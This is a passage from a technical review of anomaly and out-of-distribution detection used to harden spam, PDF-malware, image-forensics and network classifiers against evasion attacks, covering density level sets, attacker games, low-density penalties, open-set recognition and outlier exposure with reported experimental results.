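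A low cost is weak evidence that a classifier will stop real attacks if the reference points look nothing like them. Suppose a spam filter has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and the reference distribution makes every word list equally likely. A typical reference point then contains about 500 of the words. A filter that accepts every email with fewer than 300 of them would flag almost no legitimate mail and accept almost no reference points, so its cost would be close to zero, but it would let almost all spam through. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a defender looking for real intrusions has to guess the reference distribution and the level ρ, and that a classifier can solve the resulting problem almost perfectly while missing the intrusions.

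El-Yaniv and Nisenson place the artificial points nearer the data. Their algorithm divides the feature space into a grid and keeps only the cells that contain at least one legitimate example. It then draws as many artificial points as there are examples, spread evenly over the kept cells, and trains a two-class classifier to separate the two sets. It sets the threshold from the scores of the legitimate examples, as with a density estimate, and flags every input outside the kept cells. The cells shrink as the sample grows. With two features and 10,000 examples, one of their suggested formulas gives cells 0.1 wide.

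With enough data and a suitable learning method, the learned region provably converges to the density level set. Some legitimate inputs will fall into cells with no training examples, and the share of examples that are alone in their cells roughly estimates how often this happens. If 50 of 10,000 examples are alone in their cells, the classifier will flag roughly 0.5% of new legitimate inputs for this reason alone.

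### The same data in different coordinates

A density depends on the units and scales of the features, and so does a density level set. If a programmer records the feature x as y = 10x when x is positive and y = x otherwise, no information is lost, but the cluster around 5 spreads over ten times as much space. Its density falls to a tenth, while the density of the cluster around −5 stays the same.

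Applying the same 1% rule to y moves both intervals. In the original units, the filter now accepts −8.19 to −1.81 and 2.65 to 7.35. It accepts an input at x = −8, which the old filter flagged, and flags one at x = 7.5, which the old filter accepted. Designers face the same question with real features when they choose between, say, a file's size and the logarithm of its size.

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021) that even someone who knew p(x) exactly could make a given input look common or rare by choosing suitable coordinates. In the extreme case, stretching and squeezing the space gives the legitimate data the same density everywhere it occurs, so the density can't rank one legitimate input above another.

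The ratio in the Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Likewise, h(x) gives the same boundary after the switch from x to y, provided that the defender transforms the reference distribution along with the data instead of choosing a new one spread evenly over y. So the objection doesn't rule out density methods, but it shows that "rare" has meaning only relative to a reference distribution. Users of ordinary density estimates choose one without noticing when they pick their features.

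Discrete features, such as keyword counts, partly avoid this problem because relabelling their values doesn't change the probabilities. But flagging the least probable values amounts to comparing the data with a uniform distribution over all values, which was a poor choice for the 1,000-word filter.

### An attacker who knows the boundary

El-Yaniv and Nisenson treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses the attack distribution after the defender draws the boundary, instead of fixing that distribution in advance. There is a finite list of possible inputs, and input i makes up a share pᵢ of legitimate traffic. The defender knows these shares exactly, so there is no estimation error, and chooses the probability rᵢ of flagging input i. The false-positive rate Σ pᵢrᵢ may not exceed a limit δ. The attacker, who knows the rᵢ, then chooses the share qᵢ of attacks that use input i,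 and the detection rate is Σ qᵢrᵢ.

They compare the defender to an investor with a budget of δ, who buys assets at prices pᵢ before an opponent sets their selling prices qᵢ. Flagging the rarest inputs amounts to buying the cheapest assets.

If the attacker can send anything, the defender can do no better than flag inputs at random. A fixed rule, in which every rᵢ is 0 or 1, must accept some legitimate input, so the attacker sends that one and is never detected. If the rᵢ can also take values in between, they still average at most δ over legitimate traffic, so at least one input is flagged with probability δ or less, and the attacker sends that. The defender does best to flag, with probability δ, each input that occurs in legitimate traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this catches 1% of attacks. No detector can guarantee a higher detection rate against every possible attack, however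 much legitimate data it learns from.

Any useful guarantee therefore depends on limits to what the attacker can send. El-Yaniv and Nisenson found that researchers had almost always flagged low-density inputs without asking which limits would justify it. They conclude that flagging these inputs is the best fixed rule if the attacker is at least as free to use rare inputs as common ones. More exactly, for every permitted attack that sends a common input more often than a rare one, another permitted attack must shift enough weight back to the rare one. The attacker must also be able to swap any two inputs that are equally common in legitimate traffic.

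The condition fails in one of their cases, where three inputs make up 6%, 9% and 85% of legitimate traffic and 1%, 2% and 97% of attacks. With false positives limited to 10%, the defender can flag either of the first two inputs but not both. Flagging the rarest catches 1% of attacks, while flagging the second catches 2%. They consider such a case realistic, because an intruder who has watched a legitimate user will probably imitate that user's most common behaviour.

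### Why random decisions can beat a fixed boundary

Suppose that 92% of legitimate inputs are of one common type and the other 8% divide equally among eight rare types. The defender may flag 4% of legitimate inputs, and the attacker must send rare types at least half of the time. A fixed rule can flag at most four of the rare types, so the attacker sends only the other four and the common type, and the filter catches nothing. If the filter instead flags each rare input with 50% probability, the false-positive rate is still 4%. The attacker's best response is then to send rare types only half of the time, and the filter catches 25% of the attacks.

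Randomizing helps because the attacker can't predict the draw. The gain shrinks if the attacker can try again, a possibility the game leaves out. If each attempt has a 50% chance of getting through, an attacker who resends the same file succeeds after two attempts on average. A filter could prevent this by remembering its decision for each file, but a slightly altered file would get a new draw.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson worked out the best strategies under a more general restriction, first in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* and then in the longer 2010 paper. The attack has to differ from legitimate traffic by at least a set distance Λ:

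D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ Λ

An attacker who always sends the same input has a distance of log₂(1/pᵢ). With Λ = 6, for example, the attacker can't rely solely on an input that makes up more than 1/64 of legitimate traffic. Unless the restriction is too weak to matter, the attacker's best response uses at most two inputs. If it uses two, one is rarer than this cut-off and the other is more common. Because so few responses are worth considering, the defender can find the best flagging probabilities by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

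A simulation compared fixed and random rules on traffic with 50 possible inputs and a false-positive rate of 5%. It used 50 randomly generated legitimate distributions for each value of Λ, the minimum distance between attacks and legitimate traffic. Neither kind of rule worked well when Λ was small. As Λ grew, random rules missed significantly fewer attacks in the worst case than fixed rules, until Λ was large enough for fixed rules to work well too.

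These gains depend on Λ, which the defender has to assume. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe the restriction as suited to an attacker who can't eavesdrop on legitimate users. It excludes attackers who successfully mimic legitimate data, so for a PDF or a network packet, the defender has to justify a minimum distance by the nature of the exploit.

### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Blanchard and colleagues replace the assumption about attacks with data. Besides known legitimate examples, a defender often has a large set of unlabelled inputs, such as last month's email, in which some unknown share π are attacks. If p₀ is the density of legitimate data, p₁ that of attacks and p_U that of the unlabelled mixture, then

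p_U(x)/p₀(x) = (1 − π) + π × p₁(x)/p₀(x)

The right-hand side increases with p₁/p₀, the ratio used in the Neyman–Pearson rule. A two-class classifier trained to tell legitimate examples from unlabelled ones therefore ranks inputs in the best possible order for catching attacks, without labelled attacks or knowledge of π.

This handles the spammer who copied a common message. Around x = 5, attacks were 200 times as dense as legitimate inputs. If 5% of the unlabelled traffic consists of these attacks, the traffic is about 11 times as dense there as the legitimate examples are. The classifier can then learn to flag that spot, even though each copied message looks legitimate on its own.

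The method has two weaknesses. Errors in telling the two samples apart can produce errors 1/π times as large in the rate of missed attacks, or a hundred times as large if 1% of the traffic is malicious. If π is zero, the two samples come from the same distribution and the classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest mixing a small share of evenly spread artificial points into the unlabelled data. These points make the classifier learn the density level set when there are no attacks, and have little effect when there are enough real ones.

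The result also covers only the attacks in the defender's collected traffic. If an attacker changes tactics after the classifier is deployed, the new attacks will cluster elsewhere, and the classifier may not flag them unless the defender retrains it.

Blanchard and colleagues also show that a defender generally cannot certify from data alone that traffic is clean. Their method gives a lower bound on π that holds for any attack distribution, so it can establish that some attacks are present. But they prove that, outside small finite input spaces, no useful upper bound holds for every attack distribution, because for any sample size, some attacks could resemble legitimate inputs too closely to be told apart. This affects every method that learns from legitimate examples alone, since attacks that slip into the training set unnoticed become part of the region the classifier accepts.

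## How can training penalise accepting low-density regions?

A defender who trains on legitimate data alone cannot learn from known attacks. Most defenders have examples of spam or malware, and a two-class classifier uses them well near the boundary between the classes. But its training does not penalise accepting regions where neither class has data. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues suggested keeping the two-class training and adding such a penalty. The artificial points used to turn density level set estimation into a two-class problem can provide it.

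### The penalised objective

Let P₀ and P₁ be the shares of legitimate and malicious inputs in the training data, and p₀(x) and p₁(x) their densities. Let q(x) be the density of a reference distribution spread over the input space. Training then minimises

cost = P₀ × (share of legitimate inputs flagged) + P₁ × (share of malicious inputs accepted) + λ × (share of reference points accepted)

The terms with P₀ and P₁ make up the ordinary two-class error rate. The term with λ is the low-density penalty, and λ sets its weight.

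The cost adds up over all possible inputs, so the best label for each x depends only on the densities at x. Flagging x costs P₀p₀(x), and accepting it costs P₁p₁(x) + λq(x). The ideal classifier therefore accepts x only when

P₀p₀(x) > P₁p₁(x) + λq(x)

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary rule, which compares the two classes and ignores how rare x is. With no malicious examples, the accepted region is a density level set relative to q. Otherwise, the rule accepts x only if x is more typical of legitimate data than of malicious data by a margin greater than λq(x).

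As with the density level set, the penalty needs no new learning algorithm, because we can add points drawn from q to the malicious examples with a total weight of λ. If the classifier outputs a probability of being malicious, its ideal output is then (P₁p₁ + λq)/(P₀p₀ + P₁p₁ + λq), which crosses one half exactly where the rule above switches from accepting to flagging.

### What the penalty costs in a simple case

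Suppose a filter measures one feature. Legitimate inputs are normally distributed around 0 and malicious ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The reference points are spread evenly from −20 to 20, so their density q is 0.025 everywhere in that range.

| λ | Accepted interval | False-positive rate | Share of the range accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
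| 0 | −20 to 2.00 | 2.3% | 55% |
| 0.001 | −4.24 to 2.00 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.1 | −2.96 to 1.98 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 1 | −2.04 to 1.77 | 5.9% | 9.5% |

Without a penalty, the filter accepts everything to the left of 2, including a long stretch with practically no legitimate inputs. Even a tiny penalty makes the filter reject that stretch, because practically no legitimate data there offsets the penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the accepted share of the range by 43 percentage points and increases the false-positive rate by 0.3 points. Raising λ to 1 reduces the accepted share by less than 3 further points and more than doubles the false-positive rate, because the boundary now cuts into the legitimate cluster. At λ = 8, the filter flags everything, because λq(x) exceeds P₀p₀(x) even at the centre of the cluster.

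An operator who can't accept more than 2.3% false positives can shift the threshold of the λ = 1 classifier until it meets that limit. The classifier then accepts 11.6% of the range, but it misses 3.1% of ordinary attacks instead of 2.3%.

In the example, the penalty hardly lengthens the route of an attacker who starts at 4 and moves straight towards the legitimate cluster. The attacker gets through at 2.00 without the penalty, at 1.98 with λ = 0.1 and at 1.77 with λ = 1. The penalty matters when an attacker can go around the legitimate data or far past it, as in the 2013 PDF test, where the attack on the linear classifier kept adding one harmless keyword up to its limit.

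Spreading reference points evenly works poorly when there are many features, as the 1,000-word spam filter showed, and a larger λ can hardly compensate. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each distributed like the legitimate inputs above, and the reference points are spread evenly from −20 to 20 in each. Typical legitimate inputs lie about 10 units from the centre, and 99% lie within 11.7. Ignoring the malicious class, the ideal rule with λ = 1 accepts everything within 23.5 units. That ball has more than 10³⁰ times the volume of the one that holds 99% of the legitimate inputs, and shrinking it to that size would take a λ of around 10⁹⁰. A useful reference distribution has to put points close to the legitimate data, and most of the work on deep networks consists of finding such points.

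### Kernel classifiers and unequal error costs

A classifier can also enclose the legitimate class through the shape of its score, without reference points. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, partly because simulating attacks throughout training takes far more computation. Russu (2017) sets out the analysis in a doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*.

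For a linear classifier, an attack can lower the score by at most the largest weight times the total change in the features, so the possible reduction keeps growing as the change gets larger.

A score made of bumps, g(x) = b + Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), behaves differently. If an attacker changes x into x′, the thesis gives the bound

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (1 − exp(−γ‖x − x′‖))

As the change grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the reduction levels off. Suppose the kernel measures distance by adding up the changes in all features. If γ is 0.01, adding 50 keywords removes at most 39% of the score that comes from the bumps around malicious examples. If γ is 0.1, the bumps are narrower and the same keywords could remove 99%. Wider bumps therefore force the attacker to add more keywords for the same reduction.

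This bound is only a guide. It fails for the squared distance in the RBF kernel, and it covers only what the attacker gains by moving away from malicious examples, not by approaching legitimate ones, whose coefficients cᵢ are negative. Far from all the training data, the score is close to b, so wide bumps enclose the legitimate class only if b is also above the threshold.

Russu derives several adjustments from this analysis. One is to match the kernel to the expected attack. The RBF kernel suits attacks that change many features slightly, while the Laplacian kernel, which replaces the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, suits attacks that change a few features a lot, such as adding words to a spam email. Another is to use a smaller γ for malicious examples than for legitimate ones, which widens the malicious bumps. This makes the kernel asymmetric, and standard SVM training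 may not converge, so Russu instead trains a linear classifier on the table of kernel values.

The last adjustment is to penalise errors on the two classes differently. SVM training caps the size of each coefficient cᵢ at the penalty for an error on that example. A lower penalty for malicious examples therefore limits the height of their bumps, so an attacker gains less by moving away from them. This is counterintuitive because it also reduces the penalty for missing malware. Russu also cautions that the outcome is hard to predict, because the coefficients of the two classes must balance and the operator may later change b to reach a chosen false-positive rate.

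At a false-positive rate of 1%, unequal error penalties helped linear classifiers only slightly, on both spam and handwritten digits. A linear classifier cannot enclose the legitimate data, so unequal penalties mostly push its boundary away from the malicious class. This flags more legitimate inputs, and restoring the 1% rate undoes much of the shift. Changing the term that keeps the weights small helped much more. Penalising only the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly, made the filters much harder to evade for attackers who change few features.

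Kernel classifiers became clearly harder to evade. Russu trained SVMs with the Laplacian kernel on 5,000 PDF files, each described by how often it calls certain JavaScript functions, and tested them on another 5,000. At 1% false positives, unequal costs and unequal bump widths each kept detection under attack higher than the standard SVM did, and unequal costs worked better. However, Russu chose the settings by simulating the same kind of attack on part of the training data. This took a lot of computation, and the advantage may be smaller against an attack the defender did not anticipate.

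### Open-space risk

Computer vision researchers reached a similar objective from another starting point. A program that recognises dogs will meet raccoons, chairs and countless other things absent from its training data, and it should reject them all. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal definition. They call the space far from the known examples open space and define

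open-space risk = (accepted volume in open space) / (total accepted volume)

The classifier should minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. An operator can also set a hard limit on either kind of training error, such as the share of legitimate examples flagged.

In the one-feature example, suppose open space is everything more than 3 units from the legitimate average. The classifier without a penalty accepts 22 units, of which 17 are open space, so its open-space risk is 77%. The risk is 20% with λ = 0.001 and zero with λ = 0.1. Open-space risk falls as the penalty increases here, but its value depends on where one draws the edge of open space. It also weights every unit of volume equally, as an even spread of reference points does.

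A linear classifier does badly by this measure because it accepts everything on one side of a plane. If the known examples fill a ball, and a larger ball around it has twice the radius, then with 10 features about 99.9% of the accepted part of the larger ball lies outside the smaller one. To fix this, Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. The slab's share of the larger ball tends to zero as that ball grows.

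*Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) objects that the slab still extends to infinity, so some open-space risk remains. In the spam example, a slab would flag emails with scores of 0 or more, or below, say, −5. It would stop a spammer who pastes in a thousand office words, but not one who adds the three that bring the score to −0.5.

Closing the accepted region completely requires a kernel whose bumps fade with distance and a constant b of the right sign. In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) train for this sign by adding λb to the quantity an SVM minimises. They give high scores to the class to accept, so a filter that gives high scores to malicious inputs would add −λb instead.

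In ordinary SVM training, the two classes have equal total weight. The extra term makes the accepted class's total larger by λ. At the largest λ the method allows, every example of the accepted class has full weight and the others have none, so the score becomes a kernel density estimate with a threshold. Raising λ therefore moves the classifier from a two-class SVM towards a pure model of the accepted class.

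Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained classifiers on 3 to 12 classes from each of about 20 datasets and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. Their method ranked first on most measures, although two more complicated methods followed closely. Most ordinary SVMs that separated one class from all the others already had the safe sign, probably because the other classes surrounded that class. Only about half of the SVMs that separated one class from a single other class had it. A filter trained on legitimate and malicious files is closer to the second case, so without the extra term its sign is largely down to chance.

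For deep networks, limiting acceptance to a bounded region is too weak a goal. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that if the inputs and the network's units have bounded values, the features it computes always lie inside some finite box. Rejecting everything outside the box bounds the open-space risk, but it rejects no features the network could produce, and most of the box may contain no data. Penalties for deep networks therefore go back to using individual reference points.

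### Outlier exposure and related penalties

Most of these penalties come from research on image classifiers with K classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and no malicious class. Pictures of the known classes are the legitimate inputs, and the network should flag every other picture, usually by giving no class a high probability.

In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, the reference points are real images from a large and varied collection that doesn't contain the known classes. Training adds a charge whenever the network's output for such an image differs from a uniform one, which gives each class a probability of 1/K. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a network trained this way would ideally compute:

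top probability = r(x) c(x) + (1 − r(x))/K

Here r(x) is the probability that x came from the legitimate data rather than the reference collection, and c(x) is the probability of the most likely class if x is legitimate. When legitimate and reference images have equal weight in training, r(x) = p₀(x)/(p₀(x) + q(x)), so a cut-off on r(x) alone gives the penalised rule above without its malicious term.

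The factor c(x) creates false positives among genuine images whose class is ambiguous. Suppose there are 10 classes and an image is equally likely to be legitimate or an outlier, but its class would be certain if it were legitimate. Its top probability is 0.55. A genuine image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets 0.5, so any threshold that flags the first image also flags this one.

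Energy-based training penalises a different quantity, the energy of an input, which is −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), where fₖ(x) is the network's score for class k before conversion to probabilities. With three classes and scores of 10, 0 and 0, the energy is about −10, and with three zeros it is about −1.1. The penalty applies to legitimate images with energy above one limit and to reference images with energy below another, higher limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy ranks inputs by r(x) alone, so an image is not ranked lower for being ambiguous between classes. A third option is to add an output to the network, called a background class, and train the network to assign all the reference images to it. The probability of this class is then 1 − r(x).

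Random noise is the easiest kind of reference point to generate. To reduce the overconfidence they had proved, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise images and to the nearby inputs that received the highest confidence. However, uniform noise is spread evenly over the possible images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that telling photographs from noise teaches a network little about photographs of things outside its classes.

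The other methods in the comparison used the same network design and the same reference collection, OpenImages. The known classes came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The figures below for accepted images give the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold flagged 5% of legitimate ones. The "similar" images come from whichever CIFAR set did not supply the known classes.

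| Training | Accuracy, 10 classes | All unfamiliar accepted | Similar accepted | Accuracy, 100 classes | All unfamiliar accepted | Similar accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.1 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy | 94.1 | 18.6 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Background class | 95.2 | 18.8 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 31.1 | 93.9 |

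The penalties removed most of the blind spots far from the known classes. The ordinary 10-class network accepted half of the classroom photographs, while all three penalised networks accepted none. But with 100 classes, every penalty made the network accept more of the similar images than it did without one. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 images look more like CIFAR-100 images than like OpenImages photographs, so r(x) is high for them.

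The threshold fixes false positives at 5% in every row, so the table can't show them rising. As with the one-feature filter, the harm appears in another measure. Energy training reduced accuracy on the 100 classes by 3.7 points, while the other two penalties hardly reduced it. The 5% rate is also ten times what Biggio and colleagues allowed their PDF detectors, and these results don't show how well the penalties work at stricter limits.

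Bitterwolf and colleagues tested five combinations of datasets. On average, classifiers given ordinary training accepted 60.8% of unfamiliar images, and those trained with outlier exposure accepted 19.5%. A plain discriminator between legitimate and reference images accepted 18.9% when it shared its inner layers with the classifier. The exact form of the penalty therefore mattered little, but the choice of reference images mattered more. When the only reference images were photographs of house numbers, r(x) became less informative about other images, and combining it with the classifier's confidence helped.

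*AOE* (2026) modifies outlier exposure, arguing that pushing every outlier towards a uniform output shrinks the gaps between classes too much. It replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction and learns during training how much to soften it. The advantage fades when the outliers have nothing in common with the known classes, because the softened prediction is then nearly uniform.

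Unfamiliar images that resemble legitimate ones remain hard to reject. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as legitimate and 800 others as references. With the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate images, outlier exposure still accepted 69% of the unfamiliar test images. The paper's variant reduced this to 64% and raised accuracy on the legitimate classes from 77.3% to 78.9%. But the chance that a random legitimate image scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one fell from 86% to 81%, so the variant ranked images less well over the full range of thresholds.

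Some training methods also lower accuracy. In *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned with outlier exposure reached 73.9% accuracy. A method that averages several versions of the network's weights lowered accuracy to 69.9%, and the paper's correction raised it to 72.7%. With the correction and an energy score, a ResNet-50 still accepted about 60% of house-number photographs at a 5% false-positive rate, down from 75%.

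Suitable reference points may also be unavailable. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that text classifiers usually take them from large web collections such as C4, which is hard to do for less widely spoken languages. Recordings of faulty machines are scarce because faults are rare. If a defender has examples of the outliers the system will meet, adding a class for them works well, but *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on photographs of diseased plants, calls having such examples a strong and operationally demanding assumption. The assumption is even stronger when an attacker chooses inputs after the defender has chosen the reference points.

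### Reference points found by attacking the network

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) proposes a method that gets its reference points from simulated attacks. It modifies ordinary adversarial training, which searches near each training image for a small alteration that fools the network, then trains the network to give the altered image its correct label with high confidence. The ordinary method works for alterations up to the size used in training, called ε, but often fails just beyond it.

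The calibrated version searches for the altered image on which the network is most confident in a wrong class. It then charges the network for being confident there at all. The target output is a mixture that gives weight w to the correct class and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all classes:

w = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

Here d is the largest change to any pixel, up to ε. With 10 classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on an unaltered image. It falls to 41% when d is a tenth of ε, and to barely more than the 10% of a uniform output when d is half of ε. This trains the network to lower its confidence steeply as an input moves away from the training data in the direction of an attack. The researchers hoped that confidence would stay low further out.

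Calibrated training can teach a network to reject random noise images even if it never saw noise in training. In one test, researchers started from noise, searched nearby for the input that the network classified with the highest confidence, and set the acceptance threshold so that at most 1% of correctly classified, untampered images fell below it. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network accepted 83% of the resulting images, an adversarially trained one 75%, and the calibrated one none.

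The method had mixed results against altered photographs. For changes of the size and kind used in training, it misclassified 68% of the CIFAR-10 images that could get past the threshold, compared with 63% for ordinary adversarial training. For changes measured by total squared change, which neither network had trained on, it misclassified 52%, compared with 98% for ordinary adversarial training.

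The 1% limit understates the false rejections because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated network's error on untampered images was 10.1% before rejection and 6.7% among the images it accepted. These figures imply that it rejected 4% to 5% of untampered images, while the same calculation gives about 2% for the ordinary network. Most of the additional rejections were images it would have misclassified. Rejecting them is useful if a person can check them, but in a mail filter that blocks whatever it rejects, these rejections are false positives.

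The evidence for resistance to new kinds of attack has since weakened. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that training calibrates the probability of the correct class, but in use the network can rely only on its highest probability, which may belong to a wrong class. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) then attacked the networks with a search that maximises confidence in a wrong class and tries many step sizes. Against kinds of attack not used in training, the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the network resisted attack fell from 38.2% under the original test to 8.8%. The share fell from 62.3% to 9.1% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 85.3% to 75.5% on handwritten digits. On the two photograph sets, most of the apparent resistance had come from searches that stopped too early, as it had for the small neural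 networks in the 2013 PDF study.

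## What does adding a one-class model to an ordinary classifier achieve?

In 2015, Biggio and colleagues proposed a one-and-a-half-class system, in which an ordinary two-class model runs alongside one-class models and a further one-class model makes the final decision. The two-class model provides accuracy on familiar inputs, and the one-class models enclose the legitimate data. Unlike a low-density penalty, this method needs no new training objective and no artificial reference points near the legitimate data.

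### Trading a few false positives for many fewer evasions

An attacker changes only the malicious inputs, so the boundary that made the fewest errors on the training data is no longer the best one under attack. If the defender knew in advance how those inputs would change, they would move the boundary towards the legitimate class.

Suppose a filter measures one feature. Legitimate inputs are normally distributed around 0 and malicious ones around 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best boundary is at 4, where the filter makes almost no errors. If attackers shift every malicious input 4 units towards the legitimate class, half get past that boundary. With the boundary at 2.33 instead, the filter would flag 1% of legitimate inputs but let through only 4.7% of the shifted attacks.

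This comparison holds the attack fixed. Attackers who learn where the new boundary is can shift their inputs by 5.67 units, and half of those inputs will get through again. Moving the boundary makes the attack about 40% harder without stopping it.

As with the low-density penalty, the trade-off between resistance to evasion and false positives is better where legitimate data is rare. Biggio and colleagues expect such regions to be especially large when there are many features. They assume only that malicious inputs may appear anywhere in the feature space, and they don't simulate any particular attack, so training takes little computation.

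### Three scores and a combiner

The system has four parts:

1. A two-class model trains on legitimate and malicious examples and gives each input a score g₁(x).
2. A one-class model trains on the legitimate examples only. Its score g₂(x) is high for inputs unlike them.
3. Another one-class model trains on the malicious examples only. Its score g₃(x) is high for inputs that resemble them.
4. The combiner, also a one-class model, trains on the three scores of the legitimate examples and learns which combinations are normal.

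If z(x) = (g₁(x), g₂(x), g₃(x)) and the combiner is a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, the final score is

g(x) = b − Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖²)

This is the usual one-class SVM score, computed from the three scores instead of the original features. The system flags x when g(x) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that legitimate emails usually get a two-class score between −3 and −0.5. A spammer whose advertisement scores 2.5 adds 200 office words, each with a weight of −1, which lowers the score to −197.5. A linear filter on its own would rate this spam as more legitimate than any legitimate email. The combiner flags it because no legitimate email has a two-class score near −197.5. If the spammer adds only three office words, the two-class score is −0.5, which is within the usual range, and the decision depends on the two one-class scores.

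Drawing a tight region around the legitimate examples is much easier with three scores than with hundreds of word features. But the combiner encloses a region in the space of scores, and the corresponding region of the feature space may still be unbounded. A linear two-class score stays constant along many directions, however far an input moves. Far from all the examples, g₃ levels off at its lowest value, close to the scores of many legitimate inputs, while g₂ levels off at its highest. The system therefore encloses the legitimate data only if the combiner treats that high value of g₂ as abnormal.

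### Tests on spam and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 emails from a public collection, using the 500 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail. They also tested it on 2,000 PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. They trained on half of each set, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. The two-class model was a linear SVM for spam and an SVM with an RBF kernel for PDFs. They chose the settings of every SVM by its ordinary error rate, so the combined system had no advantage from tuning against the attack.

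The experiments measured each classifier's average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. Each attack targeted one classifier by following the slope of its score. For the combined system, this meant following the slope back through the combiner and the three models. One simulated attacker knew everything about the target. The other trained a substitute on a sample a fifth the size of the training set (500 emails in the spam test), which it labelled by querying the target.

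On spam, the one-class models alone did very badly even without an attack. With 500 features, a boundary wide enough to keep false positives to at most 1% also encloses much of the spam. Without an attack, the combined system matched the two-class SVM, and both detected nearly all the spam. As either attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate fell sharply, while the combined system's fell more slowly.

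On PDFs, the one-class models did somewhat better, and they beat the two-class SVM once the attacker added enough keywords. The combined system did slightly worse than the two-class SVM when there was no attack, but clearly better than every other classifier under attack. Its detection rate also fell more gradually than on spam, because the attacker can only add keywords.

These results rest on few legitimate emails. If the sample had the same mix as the whole collection, about 840 of the 2,500 test emails were legitimate, so a 1% limit allowed eight false positives. The attack also left out the density term that had helped the 2013 attack move off flat parts of the score. Biggio and colleagues argue that starting the search from several points has much the same effect, but this is true only if some of those points lie where the combiner's score slopes. If the search sometimes stalled, the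 combined system would look more secure than it is.

The design doesn't depend on SVMs. The two-class model could be a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A forest's score changes in jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow and would first have to train a smooth substitute for the forest.

### Image manipulation

Barni and colleagues built the same four-part system to detect whether someone had resized a photograph, smoothed it with a filter or enhanced its contrast. They started from 7,997 unprocessed photographs and described each by 686 numbers that record how neighbouring pixels differ. The one-class models were hard to train. To keep the region enclosing untouched photographs small, the researchers chose settings using an error measure that weighted a missed manipulation four times as heavily as a false alarm, and nine times as heavily for the combiner.

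Without an attack, the combined system was almost as good as the two-class model. It scored a random manipulated photograph as more suspicious than a random untouched one 99% of the time, compared with 100% for the two-class model. The two-class model was most useful when photographs had gone through ordinary processing. After fairly strong JPEG compression, the model trained only on untouched photographs correctly judged whether a photograph had been resized 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the two-class model and 88% for the combined system.

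The researchers then attacked 100 manipulated photographs, changing pixels until the target classifier accepted them as untouched. Attacks on the two-class model always succeeded, but the combined system flagged every resulting image. This is weak evidence of security because the search stopped as soon as an image crossed the two-class boundary. Such an image has a borderline two-class score, which is unusual for an untouched photograph, so the combiner can easily flag it.

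An attack aimed at the combined system itself succeeded every time, but it had to change the images more. The mean squared change per pixel rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for resized photographs, from 0.22 to 0.60 for smoothed ones and from 0.27 to 0.43 for contrast-enhanced ones. Even the largest of these figures means a typical change of less than one brightness step out of 255, so the images still show very little damage.

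All the images that evaded the combined system also fooled its two-class model, but the one-class model trained only on untouched photographs flagged 99% of the resized images, 80% of the smoothed ones and 77% of the contrast-enhanced ones. The combiner accepted them anyway because it had learned a single region for all three scores together, and a very favourable two-class score could evidently make up for a poor one-class score. Flagging everything that this one-class model flags would have stopped most of these images. But attackers would then target that rule, and the system would take on all of the model's errors on compressed photographs.

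### Network traffic

Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, replaced the SVMs with neural networks. The two-class model is a convolutional network, and each one-class model is an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and rebuild it. They used two datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, some of it produced by botnets (networks of hijacked machines). RIPE Atlas comes from a project that measures internet connections around the world.

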